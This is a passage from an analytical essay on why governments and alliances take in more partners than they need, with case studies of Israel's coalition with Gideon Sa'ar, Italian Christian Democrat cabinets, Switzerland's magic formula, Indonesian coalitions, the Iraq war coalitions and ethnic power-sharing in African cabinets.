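| Italy, December 1963 | 386 of 630 | 316 | Social Democrats (33) and Republicans (6) | Ideology and the low cost of sharing office |
| Switzerland, December 1959 | 172 of 196 | 99 | Social Democrats (51) | Outsiders' power to block laws |
| Indonesia, October 2024 | 401 of 580 | 291 | Prosperous Justice Party (53) | Uncertainty about rivals |

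In the Swiss and Indonesian coalitions, any one party could have left and the others would still have had a majority. The table lists a party that joined when the others already had a majority.

### Israel: four seats against a walkout

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, formed a unity government after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Departures in 2024 cut his coalition from 76 seats to 64, ThePrint reports. Either of two far-right parties could then end his majority by leaving. The Jerusalem Post's *Gideon Sa'ar to join Netanyahu's government, breaking far-right's veto* lists the Religious Zionist Party with seven seats and Otzma Yehudit, led by Itamar Ben-Gvir, with six. Ben-Gvir had threatened to bring the government down if it ended the war in Gaza.

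On 29 September 2024, Gideon Sa'ar brought the four members of his New Hope party into the 64-seat coalition. By the replacement rule for insurance, the coalition needed three extra seats to survive losing six members and four to survive losing seven. Sa'ar's party was therefore just big enough to cover the exit of either far-right party, but not both.

| Who leaves | Seats left with Sa'ar's four | Seats left without them |
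|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 68 | 64 |
| Otzma Yehudit, all six members | 62 | 58 |
| Otzma Yehudit, but one member stays | 63 | 59 |
| Religious Zionist Party | 61 | 57 |
| Both far-right parties | 55 | 51 |

Ben-Gvir's party left in January 2025 over a ceasefire and hostage deal. One lawmaker from its list, Almog Cohen, stayed with the coalition, which is why JNS's *Smotrich to temporarily resign amid Netanyahu’s coalition reshuffle* puts the government at 63 seats. Sa'ar's four seats preserved the majority, since without them the government would have had 59, or 58 if Cohen had also left.

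It is less clear that they saved the government. According to JNS, Ben-Gvir promised that his party would not overthrow Netanyahu from outside the government. Israeli law also makes it hard to remove a government, because 61 Knesset members have to vote for a specific replacement. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Parties Withdrawing from the Coalition Due to Ideological Differences* finds that such withdrawals rarely end a coalition, with clear exceptions in 1992 and 2000.

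The budget was a more serious danger. The Jerusalem Post (2025) explains that the government would have fallen if it had failed to pass one, and that some ultra-Orthodox members had pledged to vote against the budget. If three of the coalition's 63 members had done so and everyone had voted, the result would have been a 60–60 tie, and a tied bill fails. Ben-Gvir returned in March, after Israel resumed its strikes on Gaza, and restored the government's comfortable majority.

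Sa'ar's seats gave Netanyahu room to approve the ceasefire, but they protected the coalition against the loss of only one party. Once Ben-Gvir had left, Netanyahu still depended on the far right, because the exit of the Religious Zionist Party's seven members would have reduced the coalition to 56 seats. Ynetnews' *Ben-Gvir resigns from government, coalition to return if fighting in Gaza resumes* reports that the party's leader, Bezalel Smotrich, stayed and said he would make sure the fighting resumed.

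#### Why Netanyahu wanted Sa'ar

Observers recognised the new seats' value as insurance before anyone left, so the explanation does not rest on hindsight. On the day Sa'ar joined, Globes' *Gideon Sa'ar joins government* (2024) calculated that the coalition would keep 62 seats if Ben-Gvir quit. BNN Bloomberg (2024) described the new seats as a cushion against rebellion. Netanyahu himself spoke of national unity and a broad wartime government, according to JNS (2024).

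The best rival explanation is that Netanyahu wanted someone to replace Defence Minister Yoav Gallant. The Jerusalem Post's *The politics and policy behind Gideon Sa'ar's public pivot* points out that Sa'ar was a potential replacement. Netanyahu had first tried to give Sa'ar that job, and he dismissed Gallant five weeks after Sa'ar joined. But he took Sa'ar in even after that offer had fallen through, which suggests that he also wanted the seats.

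Free Malaysia Today's *Netanyahu bolsters govt with opposition lawmaker Saar* (2024) suggests another motive, that the extra votes could help pass a law on military conscription. This explanation is less convincing because Sa'ar joined without a signed coalition agreement and had not committed to voting for such a law.

Sa'ar also joined for little in return. Polls showed his party winning no seats at the next election, and he accepted a post as minister without portfolio. This fits Crombez's prediction that a surplus partner gets a poor deal, but he later got much more. He became foreign minister that November, and the following year Netanyahu's party, Likud, approved a merger with Sa'ar's party.

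Spare seats may also have encouraged rebellion. On 31 December 2024, nine of the coalition's 68 members said they would not support a tax bill, according to Israel National News. It passed by 59 votes to 58 after Netanyahu left the hospital to vote. If Sa'ar's four members were among the 59, the bill would have failed without them. But Ben-Gvir's members might have been less willing to oppose it if the coalition had still held only 64 seats.

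#### When two partners left together

In July 2025, the ultra-Orthodox party United Torah Judaism quit the coalition over conscription, leaving it with 61 seats. Shas, another ultra-Orthodox party, quit within days over the same issue, leaving it with 50. Sa'ar's seats could make up for the first loss but not for both. Crombez's model leaves out this danger of partners leaving together.

Even so, the government survived. Goldenberg (2025) reports in *Another Netanyahu ally quits governing coalition* that Shas promised not to undermine it from outside and said it might still support some bills. In 2026 the Knesset passed the budget by 62 votes to 55. *Knesset votes to dissolve, sets Oct. 27 election date* (JNS, 2026) reports that by the time the Knesset voted to dissolve itself that July, the government had become the first in decades to complete a full four-year term. A party that gives up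 its ministries may keep voting with the government, so counting seats can overstate how much its exit weakens the government.

Israel's October 2026 election gave Netanyahu's bloc 53 seats, the opposition 48 and two Arab-led parties 19. Either bloc could reach the 61 seats needed for a majority with the Arab-led parties, but The Indian Express' *Israel election results 2026* (2026) lists leaders on both sides who have refused to govern with them. Their 19 seats are of little use to the Arab-led parties if neither bloc will accept them as partners.

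### Italy: cheap seats at the cabinet table

The Christian Democrats held power in Italy without a break from 1946 to 1992, but few of their cabinets lasted more than a couple of years. The Communists on their left and the neo-fascists on their right would not govern together, so no realistic majority could form without the Christian Democrats. Their usual partners were the Socialists and the smaller Social Democratic, Republican and Liberal parties.

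After the 1948 election, Italy's Christian Democrats held 305 of the 574 seats in the Chamber of Deputies. Their first cabinet was still an oversized coalition in that chamber, because it took in three small parties, with 61 seats between them, that they did not need for a majority. Some of these partners could help in the Senate, however. The party's 131 elected senators were 42 short of a majority of all 344 members, because another 107 senators sat by right under a temporary rule.

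#### The parties in between

The Socialists joined the cabinet in December 1963. The next table compares that coalition with the ones the Christian Democrats and Socialists formed after two later elections. The quota was 316 each time.

| Election | Christian Democrats | Socialists | Small partners | Total | Total without small partners | Total without Socialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 260 | 87 | 39 | 386 | 347 | 299 |
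| 1983 | 225 | 73 | 68 | 366 | 298 | 293 |
| 1987 | 234 | 94 | 49 | 377 | 328 | 283 |

The 1963 coalition closely fits Axelrod's idea of a connected coalition. On the usual left-right scale, the Social Democrats and Republicans stood between the Socialists and the Christian Democrats. Both joined, although the two larger parties had a majority without them. The Liberals, to the right of the Christian Democrats, stayed out.

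By 1983 the Liberals had also joined, and ideology explains their inclusion less easily because they did not fill a gap between the Christian Democrats and Socialists. The coalition also did not need their 16 seats, since it had 350 without them. It did need some of its small partners that year, because the two larger parties were 18 seats short of a majority.

Insurance against the Socialists leaving is not a good explanation for including the small parties in any of these years, because without the Socialists the remaining partners would have been at least 17 seats short of a majority. The small parties could protect the coalition only against smaller losses, such as the one in January 1964, when 25 left-wing deputies broke away from the Socialists. The government still had 361 seats, but without the small parties, the Christian Democrats and the remaining Socialists would have had only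 322, six more than they needed.

#### Making room for everyone

Mershon (1996), in *The Costs of Coalition*, asked how Italian governments could break up so easily while the same parties kept returning to office. She argues that the costs of forming, keeping and breaking coalitions depend on political institutions and on where parties and voters stand on policy. Where conditions are favourable, politicians can lower these costs further. For example, a party that gives a ministry to a partner can make up for the loss with junior ministerial posts.

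Suppose the Christian Democrats hold 15 of 20 government posts and a new partner wants three. If the total stays at 20, three Christian Democrats have to give up their jobs. If the prime minister creates three more posts for the partner, the Christian Democrats' share falls from 75 to 65 percent, but nobody has to leave.

Riker's argument assumes a fixed prize, so extra posts weaken it. The argument still partly holds, because more ministers have to share the same budget and agree on the same laws. Taxpayers also pay for the new posts, so a coalition that required politicians to give up little could still be expensive for the public.

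The Christian Democrats also had to satisfy their factions, each with its own leaders and followers. A party official, Massimiliano Cencelli, devised a formula for dividing posts among the factions in proportion to their strength, and Italians still call it the Cencelli manual. *Contending Models of Portfolio Allocation and Office Payoffs to Party Factions* (Mershon, 2001) examines how the factions shared office between 1963 and 1979. More posts made it easier to bring in a small party without taking a job from a faction.

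Factions also provide the best rival explanation for the extra partners. Until 1988 deputies cast many of their votes on laws in secret, so members of a discontented faction could vote against the government without being identified, and leaders had an obvious reason to want a large margin. Prime Minister Bettino Craxi's five-party coalition had 366 seats in June 1986, 50 more than the quota, but the government still lost a secret vote and resigned. The same five parties were back in office by August, which supports Mershon's point that Italian parties lost very little by breaking a coalition.

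Neither the Republicans nor the left of the Christian Democrats could bring down the government by giving up their posts. In the summer of 1990, five ministers from the left of the Christian Democrats resigned over a broadcasting law, and Prime Minister Giulio Andreotti replaced them. In April 1991, the Republicans refused to join a new cabinet after a dispute over which ministries they would get, and the other four parties carried on with 356 seats.

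Mershon's and Axelrod's explanations complement each other. Ideology helps explain which parties the Christian Democrats chose in 1963, and the low cost of office explains why they could take them in. Mershon's book *The Costs of Coalition* strengthens the case for low costs by comparing Italy with nine other parliamentary democracies.

### Switzerland: a seat for those who can call a vote

Switzerland's executive, the Federal Council, has seven members of equal rank. Parliament elects them one at a time for four years and cannot remove them before their terms end, so a party that leaves cannot bring the government down. The usual insurance motive does not apply.

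Outsiders can also cause trouble by forcing a national vote on a new law. Anyone can do this by collecting 50,000 signatures, less than 1 percent of the electorate, within 100 days. Voters can therefore reject a law that a majority in parliament has passed. Constitutional changes always require a national vote.

The Radicals, later the Free Democrats, held all seven seats on the council from 1848. After the referendum on ordinary laws was introduced in 1874, the Catholic Conservatives repeatedly used it to help defeat laws. In December 1891 voters rejected the purchase of a large railway company. The minister responsible resigned, and parliament elected the Catholic leader Josef Zemp to the council eleven days after the vote.

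#### The formula of 1959

The Social Democrats had one seat on the council from 1943 to 1953. They gave it up after voters rejected a tax reform proposed by their minister, Max Weber, and then spent six years in opposition. In December 1959 four of the seven councillors retired together, and parliament divided the seats in a way that became known as the magic formula.

| Party | Lower-house seats in 1959 | Council seats before the change | Council seats after it |
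|---|---|---|---|
| Free Democrats | 51 | 3 | 2 |
| Catholic Conservatives | 47 | 3 | 2 |
| Farmers' party | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Social Democrats | 51 | 0 | 2 |

The three parties already in government had 121 of the 196 lower-house seats. They did not need the Social Democrats' votes to pass laws, but two of them each gave up a council seat to make room for the party.

The referendum helps explain why they might have made that sacrifice. The Social Democrats had won 26 percent of the vote. If all their supporters opposed a law, its opponents would need only 32 percent of the remaining voters to defeat it, compared with 68 percent if those supporters all backed it. Real voters follow their parties less faithfully, but a law is still much easier to defeat when a large party opposes it.

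In 1970 the Swiss political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued that the referendum had pushed the country towards government by negotiation, because politicians tried to win over possible opponents before a law reached the voters. This is the standard explanation of Switzerland's broad governments. It fits the case of Zemp closely but fits 1959 less well, because by then the referendum was already 85 years old and the other parties had just governed for six years without the Social Democrats.

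Party strategy explains the timing better. The Catholic Conservatives' general secretary, Martin Rosenberg, worked for the new formula because it put his party in the middle. Each of the three largest parties would have two seats, so the Catholics could form a four-member majority on the council with either the Free Democrats or the Social Democrats. The Social Democrats had also adopted a more moderate programme in 1959, which made them easier to accept. The threat of referendums was a reason to include them, and the four vacancies made it possible to do so once it suited the Catholics.

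#### What happened when a party went into opposition

The Farmers' party became the Swiss People's Party in 1971 and later grew into the country's largest party. In 2003 it threatened to go into opposition unless parliament elected its leading figure, Christoph Blocher, to the governing council. Parliament gave in and elected him to a seat held by the Christian Democrats, successors to the Catholic Conservatives. Four years later parliament replaced Blocher with a more moderate member of his own party. The People's Party then declared itself in opposition and disowned its two representatives on the council.

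The council kept working during the party's year outside, so that year did not show that a government needs everyone. In June 2008 voters rejected the party's initiative on naturalisation by almost two to one, though winning support for one's own plan is harder than defeating somebody else's law. The party returned to the council that December with one seat and regained a second in 2015.

Council seats do not stop parties from using referendums either. In 2021 the People's Party campaigned against a climate law that the council supported, and 52 percent of voters rejected it. The following year, the Social Democrats led a successful campaign against a business tax cut. Both parties had two councillors at the time. A party on the council has a chance to shape laws early, but the other parties cannot count on it to accept the result.

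Since 2015 the People's Party, the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats have had two councillors each, and the Christian Democrats, called the Centre since 2021, have had one. Parliament kept that division when it replaced the Centre's councillor in 2025.

The four parties won 160 of the 200 lower-house seats in 2023. Three of them are still surplus on a simple count. The People's Party was easily replaceable in 1959 but is now pivotal in the lower house, because without its 62 seats the other three would have 98, three short of a majority.

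### Indonesia: almost everyone in

Slater and Simmons (2013), in *Coping by Colluding*, studied countries where parties will share executive power with nearly any significant rival after an election, even across the deepest political divisions. They call this promiscuous power-sharing and trace it in Indonesia and Bolivia to periods of great uncertainty, when party leaders had reason to share office rather than risk exclusion.

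Indonesia was in such a period in 1999, a year after the fall of the dictator Suharto. An assembly of legislators and appointed representatives chose Abdurrahman Wahid as president, although his party had only 51 of the 500 seats in parliament. Party leaders knew how many seats each party held, but not how loyal their new allies would be or what the army might do. Wahid formed a cabinet with all the large parties and several military officers.

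He then pushed many of these partners out. He dismissed ministers from the two largest parties in April 2000 and reduced the role of other parties that August. The excluded parties joined forces, and in July 2001 the assembly removed him with no votes against. His own party stayed away. His successor, Megawati Sukarnoputri, brought nearly all the main parties back into government.

*Uncertainty, Cleavages, and Ethnic Coalitions* examines ethnically divided societies between 1946 and 2009 and argues that leaders often form oversized coalitions when they are unsure of their support. People who share a language may have different religions, for example, so an opponent can win over some of a leader's followers by appealing to their religion. If the leader's coalition already includes both sides of such a divide, those followers have fewer rival coalitions to join.

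#### From uncertainty to habit

Broad coalitions continued under later presidents, even though constitutional amendments had made presidents much harder to remove. Parliament now needs a two-thirds vote to begin the process, and the Constitutional Court must then rule on the case.

In 2019, the parties supporting Indonesia's president, Joko Widodo, had 349 of the 575 seats in parliament, 61 more than they needed. He nevertheless made Prabowo Subianto, whom he had just defeated, defence minister and added the 78 seats of Prabowo's party, Gerindra. Uncertainty about votes in parliament does not explain the decision well. A better explanation is that Prabowo had refused to accept the election result and some of his supporters had rioted in Jakarta.

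Prabowo won the presidency in 2024 and took office that October. The table adds the parties in the order that best shows which of them he needed.

| Parties | Seats | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Gerindra, Golkar, National Mandate Party and Democratic Party | 280 | 280 |
| National Awakening Party | 68 | 348 |
| Prosperous Justice Party | 53 | 401 |
| NasDem, supporting the government without ministries | 69 | 470 |
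| Indonesian Democratic Party of Struggle, outside the coalition | 110 | 580 |

The four parties in the first row had supported his campaign and were 11 seats short of a majority. Adding the National Awakening Party gave them a majority. The National Awakening Party, the Prosperous Justice Party and NasDem had all backed one of his opponents.

The seat totals stand until the 2029 election. With these alignments, Prabowo has the support of 81 percent of parliament, and any single party could leave without endangering his majority. Megawati's Indonesian Democratic Party of Struggle is the only party outside the coalition, and in August 2025 she said it was not in opposition either.

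Fear of removal does not explain the size of this coalition. The first four parties could already block a two-thirds vote, and Prabowo formed his cabinet after everyone knew the seat totals. Slater and Simmons's theory better explains how the practice began than why Prabowo continued it.

Patronage explains the later coalitions more convincingly. Parties want ministries because they bring money, jobs and influence, and presidents can create more of them. A month before Prabowo took office, parliament removed a legal limit of 34 ministries, and he appointed 48 ministers. As in Italy, extra posts made it easier to take in another party.

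Parties given a place in the coalition do not always support the government in return. In March 2010 Golkar and the Prosperous Justice Party both had ministers in President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono's cabinet when they voted against the government over a bank bailout. The government lost by 325 votes to 212, but both parties stayed in the cabinet.

Bolivia's traditional parties governed in broad, changing coalitions until mass protests forced President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada to resign in 2003. Two years later voters elected Evo Morales, who had built his support outside those parties. A coalition that includes every established party can leave angry voters with no reason to support any of them.

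### Which partners could have done harm outside?

Sa'ar could have done very little harm to the government from opposition. He had been out of government for six months before he returned, and his four votes had not stopped the other 64 members from governing. The danger came from Ben-Gvir, who was already in the government. Sa'ar was valuable because he could supply votes if Ben-Gvir left.

Italy's small parties were weak outsiders too, except when the two larger parties lacked a majority, as in 1983. The Communists were much more dangerous. They won more than a quarter of the vote in 1963 and more than a third in 1976, and had great influence in the largest trade union federation. The Christian Democrats never gave them a ministry after 1947. When the Christian Democrats needed their cooperation in the late 1970s, they consulted the Communists on policy and let one preside over the Chamber.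 Leaders can therefore win the cooperation of a powerful outsider without making it a full member of the coalition.

In Switzerland, the Catholics before 1891 and the Social Democrats in 1959 could both do real harm from outside the government. But the right to call a referendum does not guarantee a council seat. The Greens can collect signatures as easily as any other party, yet they got no seat in 2019 after winning 13 percent of the vote, more than the Christian Democrats. A party with blocking power seems to have gained a seat only when it also had many voters and other parties had their own reasons to let it in.

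The Indonesian cases differ in how much harm the potential partners could do to the president. Wahid's former partners could remove him, and Prabowo's supporters could cause disorder in 2019, so Wahid and Widodo both had good reason to want them in government. The Prosperous Justice Party had much less power to hurt Prabowo in 2024. Taking in a dangerous rival also had a drawback. Prabowo stayed in Widodo's cabinet for the next five years and won the presidency while still serving there, with Widodo's son as his running mate.

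## War coalitions and authoritarian regimes

In a parliament, the constitution fixes how many votes each party has and how many a government needs. States at war and factions in a dictatorship contribute troops, territory or money instead, and nobody knows how much will be enough. No court will enforce their promises to each other. One war coalition still included several countries with no army, although leaders in this position might be expected to have little to spare for weak partners.

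### Two wars against Iraq

The United States led one coalition to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 and another to overthrow Saddam Hussein in 2003.

| | 1991 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 30 countries sent forces | 49 countries on a White House list, including the United States |
| American share of the troops | About three-quarters | About three-quarters of the invasion force |
| Other main contributors | Saudi Arabia, Britain, Egypt, France, Syria | Britain (25%), Australia (1%), Poland (0.1%) |
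| Security Council | Authorised force by 12 votes to 2 | Did not vote on authorising the invasion |
| Members with no army | None, since membership usually meant sending forces | At least six |

In the 1991 Gulf War, about 540,000 Americans served alongside a large Saudi force and roughly 45,000 British, 35,000 Egyptian, 18,000 French and 14,500 Syrian troops. Germany and Japan mainly sent money. Foreign governments paid about $54 billion of the war's $61 billion cost.

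Saudi Arabia made one of the most important contributions, which is not counted in troop numbers. It let the coalition use its ports, airfields and border, and a ground war to free Kuwait would have been almost impossible without them. That made Saudi Arabia pivotal, as Kuwait was when it served as the base for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Syria was a surplus partner militarily, because its troops spent most of the war in reserve and the coalition had around 700,000 others.

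The United States may not have needed even Britain for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. About a week before it began, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told reporters that there were "workarounds" if British forces could not take part. Most of the other countries on the list contributed far less. Seven had no army: Costa Rica, Iceland, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Palau, the Solomon Islands and Panama, which had replaced its army with police forces. The prime minister of the Solomon Islands said his government did not know it had joined. The occupation that followed also had symbolic members. Origins' *With a Little Help from Our Friends?* gives the example of Moldova, which had 12 troops in Iraq.

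The State Department also claimed the support of 15 countries that did not want to be named. Their support could not reassure anybody while it was secret, so they were probably more useful for airspace or bases. The countries without armies, by contrast, could offer little except public support.

### Whose approval a partner can win

A leader who builds an oversized coalition for legitimacy takes in a partner because its presence makes some audience more willing to accept what the coalition does. The audience must also have something the leader wants, such as votes, money, airspace or a promise not to interfere.

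Arab governments and their publics were an important audience in the 1991 Gulf War. Egyptian and Syrian troops made it harder for Saddam Hussein to present the war as an American attack on Arabs. Israel had one of the strongest armies in the region, but its help was unwelcome because of the same audience. Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, hoping to draw it into the war and split the coalition, and Washington worked hard to keep the Israelis from retaliating. Under Riker's size principle, a strong partner may be left out because it would demand too large a share of the winnings, but the Americans kept Israel out because its presence could have driven other partners away.

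In early 2003 Prime Minister Tony Blair wanted a Security Council resolution that clearly authorised force against Iraq, mainly to persuade critics in Britain, where he faced a rebellion in his own party. The United States helped him seek one, although it was prepared to invade without it. Britain, the United States and Spain gave up when France threatened a veto and they could not find the nine votes they needed. The United States would have valued the council's approval partly because it mattered to Blair's critics.

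The Security Council can become an oversized coalition. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, but governments that want to use force often try to get all 15, and even make major compromises to get them. In November 2002 the council voted unanimously, with Syria in favour, to give Iraq a final chance to disarm. That was six more votes than the rules required, but unanimity made it harder for Iraq or anyone else to dismiss the demand as an American one.

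#### How a partner's support might persuade people

*Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (Busby, Kafura and colleagues, 2020) groups the explanations into three types. People may think a war is more rightful if an international body approves it. They may expect partners to share the costs. Or they may treat the approval as information, which is the idea behind the title of *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues, 2011). Cost sharing is a practical benefit that can matter even to people who don't care about legitimacy, but only the other two explanations can account for the value of a partner that sends no troops or money.

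A calculation shows what makes a second opinion useful. Suppose a voter thinks a proposed war has a 50 percent chance of being justified. An independent country would join 80 percent of justified wars and 20 percent of unjustified ones. A country that depends on the leader's aid would join 95 percent of justified wars and 85 percent of unjustified ones.

| Country | Voter's belief that the war is justified if the country joins | Belief if it refuses |
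|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 20% |
| Dependent | 53% | 25% |

The dependent country's support hardly changes the voter's mind, because it would probably have joined anyway, but its refusal would do nearly as much damage as the independent country's. A leader may therefore recruit dependable allies mainly to avoid the embarrassment of being refused. Ten dependent countries that decided separately would raise the voter's belief to 75 percent, less than one independent country would. If all ten were following the same patron, they would add little more than one would alone.

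The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau rely on the United States for their defence and receive American aid. On this account, their support for the Iraq War in 2003 was poor evidence that the war was justified.

Chu (2025), in *Social Cues*, instead explains legitimacy by people's desire to fit in with groups they identify with. Approval from such a group reassures them even if it is predictable. He argues that NATO represents such a group for citizens of liberal democracies. This would explain why NATO's approval can help an American president even though people know that the alliance usually leans towards Washington.

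### What survey experiments have found

Chu gave 1,000 Americans an invented news story about a humanitarian crisis in which the US government wanted to intervene, and randomly varied whether NATO and the Security Council supported the intervention. In *Coalitions of the willing?*, Johns and Davies (2014) gave 2,205 British adults a story about sending troops to protect a country from a stronger neighbour. They varied who endorsed the mission and what share of the troops would be British. Busby and colleagues asked 1,000 members of the American public and 484 foreign policy professionals about seven possible uses of force, described as either unilateral or part of a mission authorised by the Security Council.

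| Study | Audience | Comparison | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns and Davies | British public | UN support instead of no significant foreign support | +13 points |
| Johns and Davies | British public | Britain supplies 10% of the troops instead of 90% | +12 points |
| Chu | American public | NATO supports the war instead of both bodies opposing it | +26 points |
| Chu | American public | The Security Council supports it as well as NATO | +4 points, possibly due to chance |
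| Busby and colleagues | American public | Authorised by the Security Council instead of unilateral | +6 points |
| Busby and colleagues | American foreign policy professionals | Authorised by the Security Council instead of unilateral | +15 points |

In the British study, UN support raised approval from 46 to 59 percent, enough to turn a minority into a majority. The size of the effect depends on how researchers ask the question. When Johns and Davies simply asked when military action would be acceptable, 72 percent accepted it as part of a UN operation and 31 percent accepted Britain acting alone. That 41-point gap shrank to 13 points in the experiment, where the story gave people other things to think about.

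NATO's 26-point effect in Chu's experiment probably overstates what an extra ally adds. The comparison was with a war that NATO opposed, and people may react more strongly to close allies' refusal than to their support. The dependent country in the earlier calculation has the same effect. Chu reports that NATO still influenced opinion when he removed its effect on people's views of the war's costs and benefits, so information about costs probably isn't the whole explanation.

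Officials seem to care about authorisation more than voters do. Busby and colleagues found that Security Council authorisation raised average support for military missions from 51 to 75 percent among people who had worked on foreign policy in the executive branch. Support for a mission to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons rose from 34 to 70 percent. They suggest that officials care about legitimacy or sharing the burden, since experts have less need of a second opinion. But the wording of the question doesn't distinguish these two motives, because a mission authorised by the Security Council sounds like one in which other countries will help.

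#### The right partner depends on the audience

In the British experiment, American support on its own added little legitimacy, even though the United States was the world's strongest military power. It raised approval only from 46 to 50 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, while NATO's support raised approval almost as much as the UN's. The survey took place in 2010, when many British people regretted following the United States into Iraq.

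Chu found similar differences elsewhere. In Japan, which is not a NATO member, NATO's approval increased support for American interventions. In Egypt, the Arab League's approval had a significant effect, but NATO's and the Security Council's did not. British members of parliament who had to choose between NATO and Security Council backing for a humanitarian intervention preferred NATO's. These findings help explain why Syria could be a useful coalition partner in 1991 even though few American voters would have regarded its government as a moral authority.

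These three experiments tested the effects of well-known institutions, a superpower and the division of the fighting, not the effect of adding one more small country to a coalition. The British results give some reason to doubt that symbolic partners help much. People responded to Britain's share of the troops, but whether Britain sent 1,000 or 10,000 made no clear difference. A country with no army cannot reduce another member's share, and a dozen Moldovan troops barely reduce it.

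### Partners who joined for a price

Another explanation is that the United States paid or pressed many countries to join. In 1990 it cancelled about $7 billion of Egypt's military debt. It cut aid to Yemen after Yemen voted against the resolution authorising force. In 2003 it offered Turkey a package including $6 billion in grants in return for letting American troops invade Iraq from the north. Turkey's parliament narrowly failed to approve the plan, and the United States invaded without a northern front.

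These were not unusual cases. Marina Henke's *Buying Allies* (2019) finds systematic patterns in who pays and who gets paid. Some payments subsidise a country's deployment, while others are political deals on unrelated issues. The most likely recipients include states that lack the resources to deploy and states that the payers consider critical to the coalition. Henke calls the payers "pivotal states", but they need not be pivotal in the sense that the coalition would lose if one of them left.

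Payment explains why a country agrees to join a coalition, but not why the coalition's leader invited it. A leader has no reason to pay a partner that brings no military force, territory or money unless someone else values that partner's presence. The payments to weak partners are therefore evidence that leaders recruit them for legitimacy, though some payments may have been rewards for other favours or ways of keeping a friendly government in power.

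Paying a country to join can also destroy the value of its support. If the audience learns that the country joined for debt relief, its support becomes much weaker evidence that the war is justified. A leader who wants a second opinion therefore needs partners that could refuse without much harm to themselves. Payment does less damage when the coalition appeals to group loyalty, since American voters might still see NATO as the right group even if they knew that some members had struck a bargain.

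### What extra partners cost

Wolford, in *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, describes coalitions as expensive to build but militarily attractive. *Regime Type, Coalition Size, and Victory* finds that the number of partners on a side and their combined capabilities help predict whether it wins. But *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* argues that free riding and competition make a coalition's power different from the sum of its members' power. For example, a partner may hold back its soldiers because it expects others to do the fighting.

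Partners can also restrict what the coalition does. The Strauss Center's *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve* (2014) describes the usual view that allies weaken a powerful state's threats by demanding limits on the fighting in return for their cooperation. Wolford challenges this view. Even if such limits do not weaken the leading state's threats, they can narrow its options. The Arab members of the 1991 coalition had joined to free Kuwait, and President George H. W. Bush later gave their likely departure as one reason for not marching on Baghdad.

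Riker worried about sharing the prize, but a small country in a war coalition may take almost none of it and still demand a say over the coalition's aims. Palau and Iceland had no such influence in 2003, so the coalition gave up little by including them, and even a slight gain in public support could justify adding them.

### Ethnic groups in African cabinets

A dictator may take in partners because they can threaten the regime themselves, even if there is no outside audience to impress. The best quantitative study of this motive is *How Is Power Shared In Africa?* by Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2013), which *Econometrica* published in 2015. They identified the ethnicity of more than 90 percent of about 4,000 ministers who served in 15 sub-Saharan countries, mostly between 1960 and 2004. These countries, which included Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and the Democratic Republic of Congo, had 45 percent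 of Africa's population.

Ethnic groups' shares of cabinet posts in Africa followed their shares of the population fairly closely, contrary to the common view that a "Big Man" keeps power and its rewards for his own group. On average, a group with ten percentage points more of the population had 7.7 points more of the posts. The result was nearly the same for the most powerful jobs, such as defence and finance, so leaders were not just giving other groups minor ministries.

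The leader's own group did get a larger share of the cabinet than its size would predict, by about 11 percentage points. In an average cabinet of 25, that amounts to the leadership itself and nearly two more posts. The party that forms a government in a parliamentary democracy has a similar advantage, according to an earlier version of the study from 2012.

Larger groups received more cabinet posts in total but fewer relative to their size. Based on Francois and colleagues' estimates for groups other than the leader's, a group with 30 percent of the population would have a cabinet share about 17 percentage points higher than a group with 5 percent, although its population share is 25 points higher.

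Liberia before 1980 was the main exception. Descendants of freed American slaves made up about 4 percent of the population but held around half the cabinet posts. Francois and colleagues attribute this partly to international support, which helped a small group rule without sharing as much power as other governments did.

#### How much support prevents a revolt?

In their explanation, leaders face the threat of a revolution by excluded groups and a coup by members of the government. Giving posts to a group's elite wins over its followers, but it also puts potential plotters inside the government.

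An excluded elite can join a revolt now or wait for the leader to fall for some other reason. The chance that a revolt succeeds equals the outsiders' share of the population. Fighting permanently destroys part of the value of holding office, whether or not the revolt succeeds. The study assumes that people value next year's income at 95 percent of this year's, and estimates an 11.5 percent chance each year that a leader falls for reasons other than a revolt.

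Suppose a revolt would destroy 10 percent of the value of office, and a fresh start under a new leader is worth 100. Waiting outside the government is then worth about 69. A revolt is worth about 70 if the outsiders make up 30 percent of the population, so they fight, but only about 67 if they make up 20 percent, so they wait. To prevent a revolt, the leader needs enough groups inside the government to keep the outsiders below about 24 percent of the population.

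| Value of office that a revolt destroys | Share of the population the government must include |
|---|---|
| 15% | 61% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 5% | 88% |

In this model, the smallest government that prevents a revolt has 76 percent of the population behind it, even if half is enough to rule. The additional partners seem unneeded in peacetime, but there would be a revolt without them, so the coalition is not oversized.

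#### Which groups get in?

The leader must also give each insider a large enough share of the posts to make a coup unattractive. An insider weighs that share against the chance of becoming leader, and the study puts a coup's average chance of success at about 35 percent. A leader cannot shut out elites of his own ethnic group, so a successful plotter from a large group would have to share the gains with many people, while one from a small group would keep more. Every leader therefore prefers partners from large groups, because he can keep them loyal with fewer posts per person.

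Suppose five groups have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the population and the government needs 76 percent. A leader from the largest group takes in the next two largest groups and a small part of the fourth largest. A leader from the smallest group takes in the two largest groups and about half of the third largest. The two largest groups are always in government, and the smallest is included only if it supplies the leader.

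This prediction is unfavorable to very weak groups, because they cannot start a dangerous revolt and their elites cost more per person to keep loyal. In the self-enforcing coalition model, a weak player had a small role in keeping two stronger ones in check. Here the leader buys the support of many people at once, and includes a group mainly because of the number of people it could bring to a revolt.

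#### How convincing is the explanation?

The revolt-and-coup model fitted the data better than five simpler alternatives, including one in which a Big Man keeps everything and one in which the leader hands out posts at random. The alternative that came closest assumes a despot who keeps a large premium and, for appearances, gives every other group a small share in proportion to its size. The tests did not clearly favour the revolt-and-coup model for periods of democratic rule, which make up about 14 percent of the data.

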